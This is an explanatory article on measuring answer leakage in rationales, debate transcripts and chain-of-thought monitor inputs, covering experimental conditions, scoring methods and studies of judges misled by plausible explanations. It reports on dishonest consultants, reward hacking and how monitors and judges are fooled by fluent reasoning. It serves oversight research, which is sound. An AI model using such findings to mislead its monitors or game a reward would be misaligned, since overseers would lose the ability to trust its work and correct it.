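# Answer leakage in rationales, debate transcripts and monitor inputs: how to measure it and remove it

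## What answer leakage is and when it matters

Answer leakage is the part of a text's effect on its reader that comes from revealing a conclusion rather than from giving reasons for it. It is a problem when evaluating methods for supervising AI systems. In many of these methods, a person or a model reads an argument for one of the options and then decides more accurately than before. Some of the improvement may come from the reader adopting the conclusion the argument favours without checking it, though researchers tend to credit the argument itself. Research on written explanations of model predictions has dealt with the same problem since at least 2020, mostly under the name "label leakage".

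### Judges and the texts they read

A judge is the person or model that makes the decision, either by answering a question or by marking a finished piece of work as right or wrong. A monitor is a judge that looks for errors or misbehaviour in another model's work.

A justification here is any text that supports a conclusion. One common kind is the rationale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a free-form textual justification of a prediction, usually written by a language model. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Monitors read it because models that exploit a flaw in their reward function or manipulate data often say so there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could let a monitor catch more than it would by watching actions alone. A critique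 points out faults in someone else's answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models take turns making short statements and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In most later experiments, the two models defend opposing answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser is randomly assigned either the right answer or a wrong one and argues for it to the judge. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A person who questions a chatbot about something they cannot check is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

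Judges get this help because they are often weaker than the systems they judge. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can do some tasks themselves and so demonstrate them. They cannot do others but can recognise a good result, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The paper compares these two levels to the complexity classes P and NP, roughly the problems whose answers are easy to compute and those whose answers are easy to check. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may be flawed too, and so on. Debate is the limit of that series. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep training models on human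 feedback, the feedback has to stay accurate as the models pass expert level. Their experiments use weaker language models as stand-ins for the human judges.

The usual measure of success is the gain, which is the judge's score with the justification minus its score without it. Policy arguments now rely on this number. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that efforts to preserve readable reasoning are justified only if a monitor that sees the reasoning outperforms one that sees only actions. The question is current because OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model anyway. A developer deciding how much readable reasoning is worth needs to know where the gain comes from.

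### Restating, signalling and entailing

Suppose the judge must decide whether a bishop on a light square can ever reach a dark one. It cannot, because bishops move only diagonally and all the squares on a diagonal are the same colour. The judge does not play chess, but receives a note from someone who does.

A note can convey the answer by restating, signalling or entailing it, and only the first two count as answer leakage. A note restates the answer if it states or paraphrases the conclusion, as in "The answer is no". It signals the answer if it suggests the conclusion without arguing for it. "What a silly thing to ask" suggests "no" through its dismissive tone, and length, format or the adviser's choice of side can also signal the answer. A note entails the answer if it supplies a reason from which the conclusion follows and leaves the judge to draw it, as in "Diagonal moves keep the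 colour". This is the legitimate help that oversight methods are meant to provide.

A restatement of the answer can look like an explanation. "A bishop on a light square can never get to a dark one" has the form of a fact about chess, but it only combines the question with its answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a sentence a vacuous rationale. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the paper's genuine rationale is that Chuck Norris is a person and people can ride horses, while the vacuous one is that Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The paper argues that a good explanation has to support its answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deduction from accepted premises.

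Signalling may involve no meaningful words. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that an explainer and a reader trained together could settle on a trivial code, such as a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. In debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, the dishonest debater often took longer to write. To keep the judge from using this delay to identify the dishonest debater, they withheld both debaters' latest speeches until both had been submitted.

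The meaning of "answer leakage" varies across the literature. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses it for the point in a reasoning trace where the complete correct answer first appears in one continuous statement, and its instructions exclude hints and partial narrowing. This definition covers only the restating of correct answers. The wider sense used here includes wrong conclusions, since a judge can adopt those just as easily. Wrong conclusions are also easy to identify from a text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, had annotators read the models' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and infer the verdict behind each. Where the model's verdict was wrong, the annotators recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%.

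Leakage also differs from training-data contamination, in which a model was trained on the test material and may recall the answer regardless of the text it is given. It differs from unfaithful reasoning too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines faithfulness as whether a chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. Leakage concerns the text's effect on its reader, so a faithful trace that ends in "so the answer is no" still leaks the answer by restating it.

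### Why a guessable answer does not prove leakage

An obvious test for leakage is to hide the question, show someone the justification and ask them to guess the answer. This test flags explicit statements such as "The answer is no", but it also flags good arguments, and the more complete an argument is, the more likely it is to be flagged. For example, someone who reads that bishops move only diagonally, and that diagonal moves keep a piece on the same colour of square, can work out what the question probably was and what the answer is.

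Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave a clear early account of this difficulty in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They studied simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output from its input and its explanation. In their causal diagram, three things affect whether the observer predicts correctly: the input, the explanation's content, and whether the explanation leaks the output. In the chess case, the judge may already know how bishops move, may follow the point about diagonals, or may copy the word "no". An evaluation of explanations is meant to measure the effect of the content. Subtracting the judge's score without the explanation removes the effect of the input, but it can't separate content from leakage because both arrive in the same text. The gain alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge followed the argument or copied its last line.

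To estimate how common leakage is, Hase and colleagues counted an explanation as leaking if a language model, T5, could predict the output from the explanation alone. By that measure, about 85% of human-written explanations leak on CoS-E, a set of common-sense multiple-choice questions, and about 97% leak on e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They add that leaking does not make an explanation bad. People normally mention an answer when they explain it.

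These two percentages measure how often the answer is guessable. They don't give the share of explanations that help *because* they leak. They include explanations that entail the answer, and with three options a blind guess would succeed a third of the time. T5 also missed cases that people caught. When three of the paper's authors took over the observer's role on 600 items, they could guess the output from the explanation in 87 cases where T5 could not, while T5 could do so in 45 cases where they could not.

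Quality ratings don't separate leakage from useful explanation either. In the same study, crowdworkers scored explanations on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high score was whether the explanation by itself gave the answer away. A mathematical measure of information has the same problem. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain of thought can improve on the prompt alone only if it carries information about the model's output. They note that a trace can meet this condition merely by quoting parts of the output or explaining it after the fact. Jiang and colleagues describe the leaky and informative parts of ordinary prose as "deeply entangled". Separating them requires an experiment that alters the text and records what the judge then does.

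### Finding an answer and grading one

What counts as leakage depends on the judge's task. If the judge must find the answer, text that restates it gives the judge new information. A judge who knows nothing about chess can only guess at a yes-or-no chess question, but after reading "The answer is no", the judge can match the adviser's accuracy by repeating that answer. In most of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge must find the answer by choosing between two options, and in some of them only the advisers have read the article needed to choose correctly.

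When a judge grades a proposed answer, the text that leaks is instead an endorsement or rejection of that answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model, the proposer, write a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge then marked the solution correct or incorrect. Repeating the proposed answer adds nothing because the judge already has it, but endorsing or rejecting it gives away the verdict the judge has to reach.

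Suppose a pupil is asked whether a bishop can reach a square of the other colour, and writes "No, because a bishop can move at most seven squares." The answer is right, but the reason doesn't support it, since seven squares would be enough if diagonal moves could change colour. A critic who comments only "This reasoning is wrong" gives the judge a verdict, while one who explains that the distance limit has nothing to do with colour also gives the judge something to check. Elasky and colleagues make a related distinction between judges who treat the critic's stance as a claim to verify and judges who treat it as testimony to summarise. In their experiments, debate helped only where judges treated the stance as a claim to verify. The same verdict may therefore lead one judge to examine the reasoning more closely and another to accept the verdict without examining it.

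A grading judge can also get its hint from outside, as a reference answer that the experimenters present as correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined this practice with monitors that looked for errors in worked solutions to hard physics questions. They argue that such a test mixes two abilities, "checking the argument" and "checking the answer", since a monitor that only compares conclusions will pass any solution whose answer matches the reference. Of their 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong final answer, which a monitor with the reference can spot by comparison. Another 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For these, the reference doesn't help the monitor find the error and may make it more likely to accept the solution. The researchers consider these 24 cases the most important for oversight because they resemble reward hacking,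 where a system produces an acceptable output by an unacceptable route.

### When leakage matters

Answer leakage often does no harm. If the adviser is known to be reliable and only the decision counts, the judge loses nothing by copying the adviser's answer. For example, someone settling a bet about bishops in chess can take a grandmaster's answer without hearing the explanation.

The resulting score is misleading when people cite it as evidence that judges can check reasoning. Suppose a judge working alone is right on 60% of questions and has an adviser who is right on 90%. If the judge always adopts the adviser's answer, accuracy rises 30 points to 90% without the judge examining a single argument. With an adviser who is right half the time, the same habit gives 50%, which is worse than the judge would have done alone, and nothing in the first experiment would have revealed this risk.

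Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with that second adviser. Michael and colleagues wanted to study experts who have access to the truth but may not report it. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the system learns only to sound truthful. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who copies its conclusion scores no better than chance. Open consultancy lacks this safeguard, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges in that setting were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right.

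Leakage can also distort a comparison between methods. Poché and colleagues tested ways of explaining a text classifier to a language model, which then had to predict the classifier's outputs. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the model couldn't simply solve the classification task itself. They then added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with, because it revealed which label stood for which class.

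For monitors, the corresponding mistake is to credit the reasoning trace for a result that the final answer alone could produce. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a monitor correctly distinguished cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer from cases where it had not. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that reading the trace helped.

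A judge is probably more likely to copy an answer when it could not have done the task unaided. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave language models school arithmetic problems with correct working and a wrong final line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly followed the wrong line, while one of 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. A model of that size can usually do such arithmetic itself, but a weak judge facing a stronger system cannot do the task unaided.

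## Comparing a judge with and without the justification

To find out which part of a justification produced the gain, an experimenter can ask the same judge the same questions several times, withholding something different each time. A language model can answer each time with no memory of the earlier versions, but people remember, so studies of people usually give each version to a different group.

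### The conditions to compare

In the earlier example, a judge who knows no chess has to answer the question about the bishop. In the question-only condition, the judge answers unaided. In the conclusion-only condition, the judge also sees the adviser's answer, "no", but no argument. In the masked condition, the judge sees the argument, "Diagonal moves keep the colour", with the stated answer removed. In the full condition, the judge sees the adviser's whole note. In the placebo condition, the judge reads something that looks like a justification but has no bearing on the question, such as a note on castling. The score for deference is what a judge would get by copying all the adviser's answers, so the experimenter can calculate it without a judge by marking those answers.

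Suppose a judge answers 100 questions with two options each. It gets 60 right without help, 66 with the adviser's masked rationales, 80 with only the adviser's conclusions, and 82 with the full rationales. The adviser gets 85 right.

| Scores compared | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale, question only | 82 − 60 = 22 | The gain |
| Conclusion only, question only | 80 − 60 = 20 | The conclusion's effect on a judge with no argument |
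| Full rationale, masked rationale | 82 − 66 = 16 | The conclusion's effect on a judge who already has the argument |
| Masked rationale, question only | 66 − 60 = 6 | The argument's effect on a judge who does not have the conclusion |
| Full rationale, conclusion only | 82 − 80 = 2 | The argument's effect on a judge who already has the conclusion |
| Full rationale, deference | 82 − 85 = −3 | What judging adds to copying the adviser |

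The argument raises the judge's score by 6 questions if it comes before the conclusion and by 2 if it comes after. The conclusion raises the score by 20 if it comes first and by 16 if it comes second. The order matters because on some questions either one alone would have corrected the judge, so whichever comes first gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives the argument 4 questions and the conclusion 18, which add up to the gain of 22. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

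The average divides the overlap by convention, so it is safer to report the range as well. In this example, the conclusion accounts for most of the 22 questions in either order, and for at least 16 of them. The argument and the conclusion can also reinforce each other. A judge may be unable to follow a proof without knowing what it is meant to show, and then the argument helps more after the conclusion than before it.

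These differences are reliable only if the conditions are well constructed. The masked score includes the effect of everything left in the text, so a confident tone or a telling choice of examples can still signal the conclusion. The stated conclusion can be removed in several ways, and a clumsy cut can make a sound argument unreadable. The conclusion-only score depends on what the judge believes about the adviser. A judge told that the adviser is an expert will probably copy more than one told nothing, so the description of the adviser has to be the same in every condition.

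The placebo tests whether having any text to read changes the judge's decisions. If a placebo note on castling raised the score from 60 to 63, then having text to read could explain 3 of the 6 questions gained with the masked rationale, regardless of the rationale's argument.

A higher total can also hide a loss. Suppose the judge working alone was right on 51 of the 85 questions the adviser got right and on 9 of the 15 the adviser got wrong. With full rationales, those figures become 79 and 3. The total rises by 22 because the judge gains 28 questions where the adviser was right and loses 6 where the adviser was wrong. The fall from 9 to 3 matters to anyone who wants a judge to catch a mistaken or dishonest adviser.

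### People given a prediction, an explanation or only evidence

Few experiments run all of these conditions, but several use human judges to compare two or three of them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared bare conclusions with full justifications. Its 320 participants read a short table of facts and predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation of it in a neutral, persuasive or very persuasive style.

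Every participant saw the model's prediction, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Neutral explanations led people to follow the model more often, and in an exploratory analysis, much of that increase came from cases where the model was wrong. About 30% of participants scored higher than the model when they saw only the prediction, 31% when they also read a neutral explanation, and 22% to 24% when they read a persuasive one. Those differences could be due to chance, and with only 20 questions each, some participants will have beaten the model by luck. It is unknown whether the explanations would help people who hadn't seen the prediction.

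*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It measured how often people followed correct AI advice and overrode wrong advice. Adding explanations raised this rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the reported interval is wide enough to include a fall to roughly 32% or a rise to roughly 44%, so explanations may still have made people somewhat worse at catching errors.

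The nearest human counterpart to a masked condition is a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers tested ten versions of this assistance, each showing raters a different selection of the assistant's output.

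Raters relied too heavily on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. This pattern held on the sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, and where it was therefore most likely to mislead. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed a verdict became harmful. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the verdict, since the evidence-only version also left out the reasoning. An assistant can also hint at its verdict through the quotations it selects.

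### Does judging beat copying?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Comparing the judge's score with the adviser's can detect this (82 against 85 in the 100-question example).

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) call for oversight protocols to be tested against simple deference to the model under evaluation. They first re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman's team had suggested that participants did well by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

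The transcripts support a simpler explanation for the results on one of the two tests, the factual exam MMLU. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They found no such pattern on the other test, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to finish. Few participants would have known those answers in advance.

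In the invented example, suppose the judge knows the answers to 20 of the 100 questions and guesses on the other 80, which gives its solo score of 60. If it answers those 20 itself and copies the adviser on the rest, it can expect 20 + 0.85 × 80 = 88 right. That beats both the judge alone and the adviser, without the judge reading any rationales. Doing better than always copying the adviser is therefore only a minimum requirement, and this requirement is weakest when the judge has knowledge the adviser lacks. As models improve, people have such knowledge on fewer questions.

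Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions that most participants could not answer unaided, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) details the first, in which 192 people each guessed the answers to four two-option questions, talked freely with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which would look like a success if reported by itself, but the model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time.

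Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it, and the other half only talked to it. The first group reached 73% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, while the second reached 69%, significantly lower than the model. Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong but did not detectably improve accuracy overall.

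Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got contradictory statements from the model or pieced the answer together from its replies. By this count, people did something like real checking in 40 of the 192 cases where it was needed, or about a fifth.

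The second and main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's written answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, so neither did better than if they had simply copied GPT-4's answers.

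The research also left participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to steer a layperson towards the right answer.

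These experiments tested simple protocols with 2023 models and lay judges, and the researchers say little can be concluded from them about stronger protocols such as multi-turn debate. They also say they know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight protocol did better than open consultancy.

People can do better than always deferring to a more accurate AI if they decide only the questions where it is unreliable. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual human raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide when it was confident and passed the rest to people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence the AI had found.

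### How the choice of score hides the problem

A justification can seem to help or harm the same judge depending on how many of the test answers are right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten language models as judges of answers written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it, and had no reference answer. The answer is the adviser's conclusion, so this compares a conclusion-only condition with a full one.

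One judge was Qwen3-8B itself. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 94% of the answers were right, and showing the reasoning raised the judge's agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right, and showing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 58.2% to 33.2%. The two sets differ in their share of right answers as well as in subject, so these results don't establish that reasoning helps a judge with arithmetic and misleads it about facts.

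In reality, the judge changed in the same way on both sets. With the reasoning in view it passed nearly everything, which pays off when nearly everything is right. A rule that passed every arithmetic answer unread would have agreed with the truth 94.0% of the time. The rates published by Tu and colleagues make it possible to separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Qwen3-8B as judge | Arithmetic, answer only | Arithmetic, with reasoning | Factual, answer only | Factual, with reasoning |
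|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth | 75.2% | 94.6% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Answers passed | 74.0% | 99.0% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong answers caught | 18 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 193 of 384 | 55 of 384 |
| Right answers passed | 358 of 470 | 469 of 470 | 98 of 116 | 111 of 116 |
| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 57% | 67% | 55% |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed, so it does not depend on how many answers are right. It fell by 11 or 12 points on both sets when the judge saw the reasoning. On arithmetic, the reasoning appeared to improve the judge but removed most of its ability to catch errors.

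Stronger judges gave mixed results. On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement with the truth rose from 63.4% to 76.2% when it saw the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. GPT-4o stayed at 74.0%. Tu and colleagues see the increases as evidence that strong judges can sometimes find errors in a chain of reasoning. But the base rate matters here too, because three quarters of the answers are wrong and a judge can raise its agreement just by becoming stricter. With the reasoning, Claude rejected 92% of wrong answers, up from 71%, but accepted only 56% of right ones, down from 91%. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek's rose from 73% to 76%, which is better evidence that the reasoning helped, but the benefit is much smaller than the 13-point rise in agreement suggests.

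When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning for the factual questions, every judge tested, including the stronger ones, became more lenient and less accurate after reading the reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. About 46% of these answers were right, so the base rate can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible even when it led to a wrong answer. This case is more relevant to oversight, where the judge evaluates a system at least as capable as itself.

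A set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers removes the base-rate problem. Tu and colleagues built one from 140 answers to competition mathematics problems. Five of the six judges they tested on it were right less often when they saw the reasoning. Their accuracy fell by amounts ranging from about 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 24 for Qwen3-14B. The sixth, Llama3-8B, improved from 53% to 64%.

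The researchers also tested how much the way reasoning reads affects judges. They added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit in days, and left the answer and the rest of the reasoning unchanged. When the sentences came at the beginning, the share of answers that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. The effect was much smaller when they came at the end. Since the answers were the same, a large part of these judges' approval depended on the text flowing well.

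### Telling right from wrong and being willing to accept

Balanced accuracy can show that a judge has got worse at its task, but not whether it has become more lenient. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. It assumes that the judge finds each answer more or less convincing, and that these levels of convincingness form one bell curve for wrong answers and another for right ones. The judge accepts any answer above a cut-off. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres.

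Both come from two observed rates. If W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers it rejects, then:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge with a d′ of zero rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

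*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures in a benchmark called JUPE. The judges are models that can read both images and text. Each judge receives an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rates the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The images include medical scans, charts and pictures chosen because models tend to misdescribe them. The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all written by GPT-5.4 mini.

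The answer stays fixed while the explanation changes. In the baseline, the judge sees the answer without an explanation. Three kinds of explanation support the answer: a plain justification written afterwards, the chain of thought that produced the answer, and a deliberately persuasive argument. Two other kinds are placebos. The vacuous explanation uses phrases such as "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" without mentioning anything in the image, and the mismatched explanation is a chain of thought from another question in the same field. The supporting explanations back both right and wrong answers, so the judge cannot tell whether an answer is correct just from the fact that an explanation supports it.

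Across 14 judges, supporting explanations made wrong answers less likely to be rejected. Judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification, 28.6% with a chain of thought and 29.9% with a persuasive argument, so deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Judges also accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect once a supporting explanation was added, compared with 10% when the vacuous text was added.

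Judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. The average rates show how the two changes combine:

| | W | R | z(W) | z(R) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.424 | 0.233 | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 0.297 | 0.126 | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

Discriminability (d′) barely changed, while the criterion shifted well towards acceptance. Cai and colleagues got the same result when they calculated both measures for each judge before averaging. The criterion shifted by between −0.39 and −0.45 for the three supporting explanations, which chance could not account for. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, with margins of error that included zero. For plain justifications, the margin ran from −0.16 to +0.26. There was therefore no clear sign that explanations helped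 or harmed the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, though a small effect in either direction remains possible.

Overall accuracy alone would have shown little of this. It fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If 94% of the answers in the test had been right, accuracy would have risen from about 75% to 84% with the same rejection rates for right and wrong answers.

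The placebos help to explain the shift. Vacuous text made judges slightly stricter, moving c by +0.08, so judges were responding to the specific case an explanation made for the answer, not just to the presence of an explanation. Mismatched text, which was borrowed from another question, moved c by +0.95 and led judges to reject 54% of right answers. It is a poor neutral baseline because judges hold its irrelevance against the answer. Comparing genuine explanations only with mismatched ones would greatly overstate how far the genuine ones push judges towards acceptance.

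Two judges did not become more lenient when given a supporting explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with any of the supporting ones. Its criterion moved by about the same small amount for supporting and vacuous text, which suggests that it made little use of the arguments for the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 34% and 39% with one, and its d′ rose. Part of that rise may be unrelated to the arguments, because vacuous text raised Luna's d′ by 0.29, compared with 0.50 for plain justifications. On a second set of images, however, supporting explanations did make Luna more lenient.

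The eight open models were the most affected, with their rejection rate for wrong answers falling by about 20 points on average. The effect was smaller, but still present, on questions the judges could answer. On 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly, but adding a persuasive argument lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. This qualifies the idea that judges copy mainly when a task is beyond them.

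Cai and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their materials. Plain justifications written by a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.4 points, almost the same drop as with the original justifications. The effect also appeared when judges gave numerical ratings or reasoned before their verdict, and it was larger when the answer and explanation came as one continuous response. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer before grading, made them reject more wrong answers on average, but the results varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

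### Arguments for and against the same answer

JUPE's explanations always support the answer under review. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) also tested arguments against the answer. It used 100 questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one rationale for why it was plausible and one for why it was not. Groups of five people rated every answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the supporting rationale, the opposing one or both. Ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study that used the same scale.

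Opposing rationales had the largest effect. They lowered the average rating of right answers by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones, and lowered the ratings of wrong answers by about half a point. Supporting rationales raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but, unexpectedly, lowered those of right answers by 0.26 on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. In contrast, the 17 language models that rated the same material gave right answers higher ratings, on average, when given a supporting rationale.

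The gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers shows how well people still told them apart:

| Gap between right and wrong answers, human ratings | Social questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Supporting rationale | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Opposing rationale | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both rationales | 0.97 | 1.46 |

The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers narrowed in every case, so people told them apart less clearly after reading the rationales. Reading both sides did not restore the original gap. Part of the narrowing may come from the scale, because right answers started near the top and had little room to rise, but that can't explain why supporting rationales lowered their ratings. The comparison also relies on ratings from a separate study, and the effect of supporting rationales on the overall spread of ratings for the social questions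 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

These people already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from the rationales and could be misled on many questions. A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge can gain more from an argument but is also less able to notice when it is wrong.

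## Scores that adjust a rationale's value for leakage

Running a judge through five or six conditions is slow, and the masked condition requires editing every text. Researchers who study language models' written explanations have therefore looked for a single score that measures the value of a rationale's reasons, excluding any benefit from revealing the answer. To calculate it, they usually replace the human judge with a small language model trained for the purpose. The main scores appeared between 2020 and 2024, so their results for particular models are out of date. The ways they fail still matter, because evaluations that use current models as judges can fail in the same ways.

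### Simulatability and Rationale Quality

Simulatability becomes a score by subtraction:

simulatability = accuracy given the input and the explanation − accuracy given the input alone

Accuracy here means how often an observer, called the simulator, predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a variant called Rationale Quality, in which the simulator has to give the correct answer. They changed the target because their experiments added so much noise to a model that its answers were often too garbled to predict. Rationale Quality is the gain with a trained model as the judge.

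Neither score controls for leakage. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained separate copies of T5 to answer from the question alone, a human-written rationale alone, or both. On CoS-E, the rationale-only copies also saw the answer options. The question-only figures below are calculated from the other columns.

| Accuracy (%) | Question only | Rationale only | Both | Rationale Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
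| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 | 7.77 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 | 21.26 |
| CoS-E, five options | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 | 19.09 |

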